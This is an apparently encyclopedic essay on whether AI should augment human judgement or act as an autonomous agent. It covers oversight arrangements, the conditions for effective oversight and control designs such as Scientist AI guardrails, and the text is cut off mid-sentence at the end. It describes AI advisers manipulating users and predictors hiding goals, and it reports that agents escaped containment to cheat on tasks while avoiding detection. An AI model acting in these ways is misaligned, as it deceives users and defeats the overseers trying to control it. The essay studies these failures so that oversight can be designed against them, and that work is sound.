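# AI as an aid to human judgement or as an autonomous agent, and whether collective-intelligence designs keep people in control

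## Two ideas of what AI is for, and what it means to be in control

Artificial intelligence (AI) can aid human judgement or act on its own. Augmentation is the use of AI to improve a person's judgement or work while that person still makes the decisions. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little or no human direction. Developers build both, often from the same underlying model, and disagree about which is safer and which will prevail. There is a related dispute about how people stay in control. Many companies and lawmakers hold that people are in charge of an AI system as long as someone approves its actions or can stop them. Others would connect people and machines in a network and rely on its collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems together. Under either approach, people may have real influence over what happens or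 only appear to have it.

### Partners and replacements

Both ideas are about as old as the field. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) starts from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It proposes a study in the summer of 1956 of how to make machines that use language, form abstractions, solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. It does not describe anyone working alongside the machine.

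The American psychologist Licklider (1960) described in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* how he had kept a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed a few seconds to see what they meant. He also found that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare events that nobody had planned for. Computers would do the searching, calculating and plotting in between.

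Licklider distinguished this partnership from some large military and industrial systems that engineers had tried and failed to make fully automatic, leaving human operators to do whatever could not be automated. The people in such systems, he wrote, "are there more to help than to be helped". He also conceded that machines alone would probably come to dominate thinking in the distant future. He guessed that the partnership would last fifteen years before then, though he wrote that the figure "may be 10 or 500".

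In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) set out a fuller design for the partnership. He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He imagined an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect sketches a building on a hillside, and the clerk works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about the window. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole combination of a trained person and their equipment, language and methods, so a faster computer was only one way to get a better result.

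The vocabulary has since become muddled. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out that many systems labelled "human-in-the-loop" are really AI-in-the-loop, meaning that the person controls the system and the AI supports the person. They add that evaluators of such systems tend to measure the machine's performance and neglect the expert's part in the outcome.

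### One invoice, four arrangements

Suppose a supplier emails a company an invoice for €4,800, and the company uses a language model, a program that reads and produces text, to help with its accounts. The same model can take part in the payment in several ways.

The company may use it as a tool. Tool AI, a term that Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell brought into debates on AI safety, returns information or plans but does not itself act in the world. The model compares the invoice with the purchase order and reports that the quantities match but the bank account is new. An accounts clerk reads the report, telephones the supplier and makes the payment herself. This is also augmentation, because she judges better with the report than without it. If she simply pays whatever the report recommends, the software is still a tool, but it is not augmentation, because she is no longer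 using her own judgement.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. For example, a model may fill in a payment order, but the payment isn't sent until a clerk approves it, so it is delayed if she is away.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Now the software pays invoices as they arrive, and the clerk has an hour to cancel each payment. If she goes home early, the payments still go through.

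A human over the loop sets the goals and limits beforehand. The finance manager instructs the agent to pay known suppliers up to €5,000 and to refer any new bank account to a person. She reads the log at the end of the month and revises the rules. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that agents need this kind of oversight in addition to the other kinds. They reason that approving each small action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, while a review of overall patterns comes too late for harms that build up across many actions.

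In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish between a gate and a switch by what happens when the person is absent. An approver is a gate, because the process produces nothing without her contribution. A watcher is a switch, because she can redirect a process that otherwise runs without her. An older ten-level scale of automation put the two on neighbouring steps, with the computer acting if a person approves at one step and acting unless a person vetoes in time at the next. Baum and Laux think the scale hides a difference in kind. They treat setting rules in advance as another form of human-on-the-loop control, and distinguish it from ordinary design by whether the person can inspect the results and revise the limits.

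How quickly decisions must be made limits which position a person can take. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends human approval for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. One person can also hold several positions at once. The clerk may have to approve each new supplier but only watch routine payments, so whether a human is in the loop can be answered only for a particular decision, not for a whole system.

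### Agency as a matter of degree

The model stayed the same in all four arrangements. The software around it and the permissions that the company gave it were what changed. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, therefore treat agency as a property of a configured system, which they write as

S = (M, H, E, U)

Here M is the model, E is the environment it operates in, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority. H is the "harness", the software that gives the model instructions, memory, tools and credentials, and contains any approval step.

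The harness turns the model's text into action. The model produces a line of text that names a tool, such as a search of the supplier database. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next line. A system whose tools only read documents can only report, but the same model can spend money if the harness includes a tool that submits bank transfers. The harness also affects competence. Zhu and Cai cite work on coding agents in which a redesigned interface changed performance although the model stayed the same.

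They measure how far a system has moved towards agency along three dimensions:

- **Delegated authority** runs from recommending, through reversible action under approval, to changing things directly.
- **Temporal persistence** runs from a single response to duties that recur over months.
- **Environmental coupling** runs from a test copy that staff can reset to live services and physical equipment.

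A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another, so no sharp line separates tools from agents. For example, a weak model may have access to a company's bank accounts while a far more capable one does not, so a model's capability alone does not show what it can do to the accounts.

The move towards agency also changes the job of the overseer, the person whose task is to check the AI's actions or outputs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a basic chatbot gives its user one output to assess per question. An agent produces a stream of intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and the person reviewing them is usually also trying to get work done with the agent.

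### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Mitchell and colleagues stress that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable, and Zhu and Cai warn against taking an available takeover button as proof of control. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most useful account of what else control requires in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. To see what each condition adds, suppose that the €4,800 invoice is a forgery, made by a fraudster who copied the supplier's letterhead and put in a different account number.

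*Causal power* is the ability to make a difference to the relevant part of the world, so the clerk must be able to stop the payment. Sterz and colleagues contrast real options with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A cancel button that stays on the screen after the bank has completed the transfer is a pseudo-option, and so is a "reject" button that returns the invoice to a queue from which the agent resubmits it.

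*Epistemic access* is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. If the approval screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, the clerk cannot detect this fraud however careful she is. A less obvious problem arises if the screen displays the model's own summary, "details match our records". Baum and Laux ask whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means. A clerk who knows the invoice only through the summary could not, so her approval adds little to the check the model has already made.

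*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any of the courses of action open to her and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues include the capacity to stay attentive, and give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The clerk who approves three hundred payments in an afternoon is at risk of approval fatigue, the decline in attention from approving many requests in a row. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, also weakens self-control. Improving the agent can therefore weaken oversight, because automation bias is especially likely when the system performs well and a person with other work to do has good reason to look elsewhere.

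An overseer with *fitting intentions* wants to reduce the risk and gives other people's interests their due weight. If the clerk's manager judges her by how many bills she pays on time, the clerk has a reason not to telephone the supplier. Sterz and colleagues also note that people who must file a report each time they override a system may stop overriding it.

Effective oversight meets all four conditions, so the overseer can detect and prevent errors. Nominal oversight is part of the procedure but fails at least one condition. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside because both produce a log with a name and a time beside every payment. Baum and Laux deny that someone who approves everything without judgement is an overseer at all. On their account, an approver is part of the process, while an overseer stands outside it and corrects it. One person may do both jobs, but loses some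 critical distance.

Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues call an overseer effective when she is effective enough for the context, without settling how much is enough. A glance may be enough for a €40 stationery bill but would be reckless for a €400,000 one. They also acknowledge that a different purpose, such as accountability, could lead to a different definition. Their definition still affects who is to blame, because they take its first three conditions to be exactly those of moral responsibility. By that standard, a clerk who could not see the account number is not morally responsible for the lost €4,800, even though the log has her name on it.

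To tell which kind of oversight a company has, we need to know what would have happened if an invoice had been forged. The number of interventions does not show this. A clerk who approves everything has no effect on which payments are made, even though each one needs the clerk's approval. A watcher who has not touched the controls in a year may still be doing the job well, if she would have stopped a bad payment.

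### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers had already built a theory of control on that sort of question. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it was demanded that such weapons remain under it. They argued that a human presence is not enough, because a soldier who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls nothing of importance. They proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful control, which apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines.

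Under the *tracking* condition, a system must be "responsive to the *human* moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Responsiveness is a matter of what would happen if things were different. For the accounts department it comes to a pair of conditionals, which must hold across a wide range of circumstances:

1. If the company owed the money, the system would pay.
2. If the company did not owe the money, the system would not pay.

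A good record does not establish either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies correctly, but researchers found that it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. An agent that pays any bill with a familiar letterhead could go for years without an error and then pay the first forgery it receives. Tracking can also fail at a higher level. Baum and colleagues distinguish reasons close to an action from remote ones such as plans and values. By paying every genuine bill correctly and promptly, the agent might wreck the treasurer's plan to hold cash until the end of the quarter.

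The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. That person need not be present at the crucial moment. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the time of a crash, yet the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, the loss of the €4,800 may trace back to the manager who gave the agent access to the bank without finding out how it handles a changed account number. Appointing someone to take the blame is not enough. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the responsible person needs suitable training and a technically feasible way to act.

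On this theory, a person can have control without being close to the action. A manager who sets good limits in advance may have it, while a clerk who approves every payment may not. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a system should track; those of designers or legislators may count as well as the operator's. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Kozlovski adds that reasons do not always favour one course of action. Suppose the company has cash for only one of two overdue bills, one from a small supplier that may go out of business and the other from a large one that will charge a penalty. An agent could take account of every relevant reason, and those reasons might still not settle which bill to pay.

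## The case for AI that extends human judgement

When reasons do not settle a choice, advocates of augmentation want a person to make it, with better information than she would have had alone. They argue that a system which only informs people has fewer ways to do harm than one that acts. They also argue that people keep their pay and political influence for as long as others need their judgement. Addressing the safety concern would not necessarily address the economic one, because an agent that followed its owner's instructions perfectly might never escape control and could still leave everyone else with less power.

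### Google Maps as a model for safe AI

In 2012 Karnofsky argued that the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build a powerful AI agent whose goals would be good for humanity, had neglected a safer design. The passage, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with the example of Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

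Karnofsky compared the instructions inside a tool and an agent. Both start from a body of data D and calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P. An agent then carries out A. A tool reports A to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would also score well. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In most existing software, programmers can separate the calculation of the best action from its execution.
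2. Intelligence in general probably has the same structure, because a system has to list and score possible actions before it executes any of them.
3. Programmers could therefore give even a very capable AI an instruction to report in place of the instruction to execute.
4. A program that only calculates and reports has no reason to deceive its user.
5. So people could get extraordinary use out of such an AI at far less risk than an agent would pose.

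Karnofsky admitted that he was not highly confident of the second premise. Some critics worried that a tool might do something dangerous to gather the data it needed. He replied that a tool treats its data set as fixed and can only recommend collecting more, and that people could relax their review of such recommendations once experience showed that this was safe. Other critics expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to come from a program that rewrites its own code and so becomes an agent. He thought that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and that the result could be another tool.

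Under this design, nothing happens until a person acts, so she has causal power by default. Her epistemic access depends on the quality of the report she receives.

### Why advice also needs a specification

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected that people cannot always check an AI's report on what it recommends. A driver can check a suggested route against a map, but harder problems do not allow this. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to work out for themselves whether the protein will fold as predicted. They could test the protein in a laboratory, but many plans cannot be tested before they are carried out.

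The obvious remedy is to tell the system to produce plans that people can understand, which requires it to select among possible explanations and its designers to specify what makes one better than another. Yudkowsky noted that "describe the consequences of an action to the user" sounds harmless until it becomes a formal instruction such as "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality". A system following that instruction chooses its words for their effect on the user's mind.

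In an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will die soon and unavoidably, and that the report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient ends his life, so the disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction was accurate. Scoring the system by how good the outcome is does not solve the problem either, because a false statement might lead the patient to do what the system counts as good. Scoring it by the patient's happiness favours answers that persuade him to take drugs.

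Yudkowsky thought that a planning system that only gives advice might turn out to be the best choice, but that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software, pointing out that cars adjust their fuel mix and computers reallocate memory without asking anyone. He wrote that he had not made much progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI.

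The objection defeats Karnofsky's fourth premise as a general claim. A program doesn't have to carry out plans to manipulate people. Its developers only have to select its answers by what people do or feel after reading them. Google Maps is safe from this because its score depends on the road, not on the driver's reaction.

### Advice that does not aim at acceptance

The engineer Eric Drexler tried to preserve this feature of Google Maps in more capable systems. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that an adviser optimised for results will tend to manipulate its clients' decisions, but denied that useful advice requires this kind of optimisation. A little notation shows the difference. Suppose that an adviser sends a message m, that the client then takes action a with probability P(a | m), and that the action has value V(a). An adviser trained on results is rewarded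 for

Σ P(a | m) × V(a), summed over all the actions a.

The adviser can raise this total by changing what the client does, whether or not its message is true. Developers could instead score the adviser on how well it estimates V(a) for each action, assuming the client takes that action. The adviser would then gain nothing by making one option look more attractive than another. Viliam_Bur's patient would get a list of treatments with their projected costs, benefits and risks, and the adviser would score no better if he despaired.

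This is a good answer to the charge that advice must manipulate, but designers must still decide which options to list and what counts as a benefit. Drexler also warned that competition may favour systems with "perversely appealing messages". People may also go wrong by deferring to honest advice when it is mistaken, which experiments can test.

Drexler's larger proposal was *comprehensive AI services*. He started from the tasks people want AI to do, such as translating a document or designing a machine, whereas many researchers had imagined advanced AI as a single general agent that improved itself. Developing a new AI system is itself a set of tasks, so a sufficiently broad collection of services could include developing further services, and AI could improve quickly without any one program rewriting itself. He concluded that general agents "offer no compelling value", because bounded services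 could do everything people had expected of such agents.

On this model, engineers might use one system to propose bridge designs, a second to test their strength and a third to estimate their cost, and then choose a design themselves. They could also use one system to check another. Drexler also argued that oversight need not slow research, because people can guide and monitor the work without taking part in every step.

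Some services are agents rather than tools, however. Drexler included agents among the products that such an economy would supply, as long as their tasks were bounded. Bounded services can also combine into something less bounded. If a company connected a program that reads invoices, one that matches them to orders and one that sends money, and removed the people in between, the programs would together form an agent. Drexler listed the conditions for avoiding such emergent behaviour as a subject for further study, and acknowledged that the services could help bad actors or speed up the development of dangerous agents.

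### Scientist AI, from explanation to veto

Leading companies have since concentrated on generalist agents, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. He and his co-authors think current training methods can produce unwanted goals even in a system meant only to answer questions. A language model first learns to imitate text by people, who have goals and sometimes deceive. Developers then reward it for answers people like, which is close to the situation Yudkowsky described. In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had recently escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection.

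Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ability to act in the world). They claim that an AI needs all three to cause a loss of human control. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have intelligence but no goals, and could act only by answering questions with probabilities.

It begins with a *world model*, which generates theories to explain observations. The world model weighs each theory T against the data D by a rule of the form

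P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T)

where L(T) is the length of the theory in bits. A theory gains weight if it makes the data likely and loses weight if it is long. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the outset, and Bengio and colleagues expect this to penalise any theory that contains a hidden agenda. The world model also treats a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, and not as a fact. The claim "AI will never surpass humans" then becomes something to explain, perhaps by the author's beliefs or motives.

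A second component, the *inference machine*, answers questions. Given a question X, it estimates the probability of an answer Y by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summed over all the theories T.

The inference machine is meant to give calibrated probabilities, so that events given a 15 per cent chance happen about 15 per cent of the time. Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and two theories explain the evidence equally well. According to one, the patch has a 30 per cent chance of corrupting a customer database; according to the other, it has none. The inference machine would average the two and report a 15 per cent risk, whereas a system that settled on the second theory would report no risk.

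The last step is to use this estimate as a guardrail. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that the agent's proposal would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the proposal if that probability exceeds a threshold. This should make it harder for the agent to exploit a loophole in any one interpretation. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and that it is not yet clear whether the guardrail could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals.

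They also discuss how a predictor might come to act as an agent. Publishing an election forecast can influence the result, so several different forecasts might each come true if published, and the predictor could choose between them. To prevent this, they suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, and giving the system no memory from one question to the next. A user could also create an agent more directly, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having another program carry out each answer. Technical design alone cannot prevent that, so they also call for laws and security measures.

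Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have since turned the proposal into a formal argument. Its main requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant": the updates to the predictor depend on a fixed dataset and on prior assumptions, and never on what happened after someone used a prediction. The guardrail compares the odds of harm H if the system releases an output with the odds if it withholds it. It blocks the output when

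log-odds(H | release) − log-odds(H | withhold) > α

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)) and α is the threshold. If the chance of a corrupted database is 1 per cent without the patch and 15 per cent with it, the difference is about 2.9 in natural logarithms. With α set at 1, the system would not install the patch.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions to let serious harm past the guardrail. They argue that such patterns are rare among the predictors training starts from, and that nothing in training rewards them.

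The result covers hidden goals in the predictor but not unintentional mistakes or deliberate misuse, so it is narrower than the phrase "safe by design" suggests. The guardrail can assess safety only from the data, so it will miss a hazard if the data contains no sign of it. The step that separates claims from facts has a set of requirements but no finished algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build such an AI, and that the work continues. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces plans for experiments to test the assumptions. It also acknowledges that the proof does not extend to larger agentic systems built on the predictor, which the group is now researching.

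If the guardrail works, a machine assesses the patch and nobody needs to approve it. People instead decide beforehand what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, which puts them over the loop. That may be better than relying on a tired approver, but people then depend on the predictor to know the risk. *AI Safety* (2026) places Scientist AI within a wider set of safeguards and suggests supplementing its assessments with partly independent controls.

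### How much control to give up

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against autonomy because of the risk of ordinary errors, breaches of privacy and hijacking by outsiders. None of these risks requires an AI to have hidden goals. The paper distinguishes five levels of agent by how much the model determines what a program does.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still control |
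|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to go on | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing, by default |

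Mitchell and colleagues considered how increasing an AI system's level of autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. At the lower levels, a wrong answer from the model may lead to the wrong choice of tool. In a multi-step agent, one error leads to another. Up to the fourth level, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. At the fifth level, the agent writes and runs its own code and can create breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should build systems at this level, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

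Mitchell and colleagues based their case against fully autonomous agents on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. Their analysis finds that some benefits, such as assistance to users, grow with autonomy. Their strict conclusion therefore depends heavily on their definition of full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that runs its programs in a sealed test environment creates new code, but a person has set the limits on what it can reach. Proponents of full autonomy reply that fully autonomous agents could compensate for human error and irrationality, or that AGI would be fully autonomous by nature. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over AGI too, if anyone builds it.

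Their historical example supports augmentation for a reason they do not state. They recount that in 1980 computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before staff compared different warning systems and recognised a false alarm. The computers only supplied information, so they were tools in the sense used here, but they were still dangerous. The staff prevented a disaster because they had other evidence to check the warning against.

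### Bargaining power

The economic argument applies even to an AI that never makes a mistake. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguishes AI that complements people's labour, making it more valuable by letting them do things they could not do before, from AI that substitutes for it, making them easier to replace by replicating what they already do. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, which Brynjolfsson thinks has encouraged researchers to aim at imitation.

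Brynjolfsson next draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, under which whoever controls an indispensable asset has bargaining power. For most of history, useful knowledge was in people's heads, where no employer could own it. No one person could hold enough of it to run even a medium-sized business, so power had to be dispersed. Once a company can record the knowledge in software, it can own, transfer and concentrate it. Since economic power tends to bring political power, Brynjolfsson concludes that widespread replacement of workers by machines could leave most people unable to improve their position. A government could share out the proceeds, but the recipients would depend on those who controlled the technology and would have little power to resist a change in the terms.

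Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more wealth than automation. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had leisure and unlimited clay pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. Brynjolfsson reports that 60 per cent of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

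Companies may automate too much because replacing a worker in a known task is easier to plan and measure than inventing a new way of working, and because managers do not bear the costs to the worker's community. American tax law adds to the incentive. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on income from labour and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. A venture that makes a billion dollars in profit with no employees generates far less tax than one that makes the same profit and employs a thousand people. Brynjolfsson proposes removing such incentives rather than slowing the technology down.

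Some of his evidence predates the current language models. He cites his own 2018 finding that machine learning could not do every task in any of 950 occupations. He also concedes that complements and substitutes are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. A program that doubles one accountant's output may put another out of work, but demand for accountants can grow instead, as demand for pilots did after the jet engine was invented.

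Brynjolfsson's augmentation also differs from the kind that leaves each decision to a person. A worker who directs a team of AI agents to make something new may be indispensable even though she approves none of their individual actions. A clerk whose only task is to press "approve" has no scarce knowledge, so her employer could easily replace her, and her nominal oversight would not protect her bargaining power.

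### Advisers and hard bargainers

In *Two Models for Agentic AI*, an essay published by Gulf Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu contrasts an "AI as adviser", which gives a person tailored recommendations, with an "autonomous AI", which decides on her behalf. He thinks that people learn and find purpose by making their own decisions, and that a focus on autonomous agents would lead companies to automate more jobs.

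Suppose a part costs a supplier €60 to make and is worth €100 to the only buyer. Any price in between benefits both, and they divide a gain of €40. A buyer who could credibly refuse to pay more than €61 would get nearly all of it. Most people lack the nerve to do this, or care about their reputation or fairness. But a company could train an AI agent to hold out every time, and the supplier could not persuade it to give way. If the supplier then acquires an agent that never accepts less than €99, there is no deal and the €40 is lost. Acemoglu compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each waits for the other to swerve. An AI adviser might recommend the same hard line, but a person would decide whether to take it.

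In this example the harm comes from the ability to make a commitment that nobody will reconsider, not from owners losing control, since each agent does exactly what its owner wants. A ruthless manager who always followed her adviser could cause the same harm, and a company could avoid it by training its agent to compromise. Acemoglu's argument therefore supports leaving decisions to people only where the person is both free and inclined to be more reasonable than the machine.

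Acemoglu complains that the biggest unanswered question is which type of agent the industry wants to build. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, gave one answer in November 2025, when he announced that his team would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that serve people and stay within limits, without a high degree of autonomy. Such a declaration does not bind a company if its rivals choose otherwise. Drexler argued that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, but the essayist Gwern Branwen expects agents to outcompete tools.

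## The case that autonomous agents will displace assistants

Branwen, who writes as Gwern, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that buyers and developers will want agents rather than tools. He says agents are worth more because they do not wait for people, and become more capable because they can choose what to learn from. If he is right, anyone who relies on Karnofsky's tools or Bengio's Scientist AI will lose ground to rivals whose agents are more valuable and more capable.

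### Waiting for people

The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the remaining steps come to take up most of the time. Suppose a share-trading program needs a person's decision before each trade, and the person accounts for half of the delay. Even if the program's half took no time, the firm could trade only twice as fast. A rival that removed the person would not face that limit. Gwern thinks this explains the heavy losses at the trading firm Knight Capital. No profitable firm in that business could keep many people in the loop, so staff struggled to find the fault and step in before the losses grew.

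People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were often not grandmasters chose among moves the program suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, decided more and more games, and that people now mostly prepare opening moves for the program. However, chess suits machines unusually well because the rules never change and nobody disputes who won.

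His example of a displaced tool comes from YouTube, which had recommended videos using a system that predicted what a viewer would watch next. YouTube replaced it with a system that took account of the later effects of each recommendation. The new system was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". The new system still only recommended videos, but it was more valuable because it chose them for their effect on people. Yudkowsky worried that advice could be chosen in the same way.

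Gwern bases his argument on the claim that people pay for results. A traveller, for example, would rather be taken to a destination than given directions. Gwern concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many machines failing together may slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

### The price of approval

A small calculation shows how strong that pressure is. Suppose that an agent takes *a* seconds over each step, that a person takes *h* seconds to approve a step, and that a share *q* of the steps needs approval. The mean time per step is

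a + qh

so the work takes 1 + qh/a times as long as it would with no approval. The table gives the results for a job of 600 steps when *a* is 2 and *h* is 20.

| Steps that need approval | Mean time per step | Whole job | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 seconds | 20 minutes | none |
| One in twenty | 3 seconds | 30 minutes | 1.5 times |
| All | 22 seconds | 3 hours 40 minutes | 11 times |

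Gwern argues against having people approve every action, and that arrangement does look doomed, because the work takes 11 times as long. But a company that can identify the riskiest 5% of steps can keep a person involved by having them approve only those, which adds ten minutes.

The pressure to approve fewer steps returns as agents get faster. If the agent needs only 0.2 seconds per step, approving one step in twenty makes the job take six times as long as it would without approvals. To get back to 1.5 times as long, the company must cut approvals to one step in two hundred. The person still approves sixty steps an hour, but about ten times as many steps go unreviewed.

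The formula also omits the cost of errors. Let *e* be the chance that a step is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the share of errors that the approver catches. Leaving aside the cost of delay, approval pays for itself when

e × c × L > the cost of the approver's time.

A clerk who costs €36 an hour spends 20 cents' worth of time on each approval. If one invoice in a thousand is a forgery and she catches half of them, checking a €4,800 invoice saves €2.40 on average, while checking a €40 stationery bill saves 2 cents. She should check the €4,800 invoice and let the stationery bill go through unchecked.

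This depends on *c*. If the screen hides the account number, she catches none of these forgeries and her approval only delays payment. It also depends on how her cases are selected. A random sample of one invoice in twenty will include only about 5 per cent of the forgeries, and an agent that refers only the invoices it doubts will pay any forgery it finds convincing. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can cascade through a workflow. *L* may therefore be much larger by the time someone looks.

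### When waiting does harm

Waiting for human approval is sometimes more dangerous than acting without it. Suppose a malicious program starts on one computer and the number infected doubles every minute. An agent that disconnects infected machines after one minute has two to deal with, while one that waits ten minutes for approval has 1,024. A fixed rule could do this job as well as an agent, because disconnecting an office computer is simple and easy to reverse. An agent becomes useful when the right response depends on the circumstances, for instance if one of the machines runs hospital equipment, but a wrong decision would also do the most damage in such cases.

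For other tasks, there may be no person to wait for. Gwern reports that the US Air Force has struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he sees signs that the workload is turning them into rubber stamps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a survey and interviews with people who build agents, gives more ordinary examples. One team's agent prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. Several teams said that agents taking minutes over a task were still ten times faster than people, which matters most where staff are scarce and the task distracts them from their main job. If a clinician could be seeing patients instead of doing paperwork, keeping her in the loop reduces the time she has for them, a loss that the approval formula omits.

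### Learning by acting

The second half of Gwern's argument, about intelligence, begins with a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool, and better where acting helps, because it can always choose to only report. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

His more substantial point is that a system learns faster if it can choose its own data. Suppose a program must find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. It needs on the order of a thousand tests if the temperatures are random, but only ten if it can choose each one, because each test can then halve the remaining range. For simple problems like this, choosing the data reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε from the order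 of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

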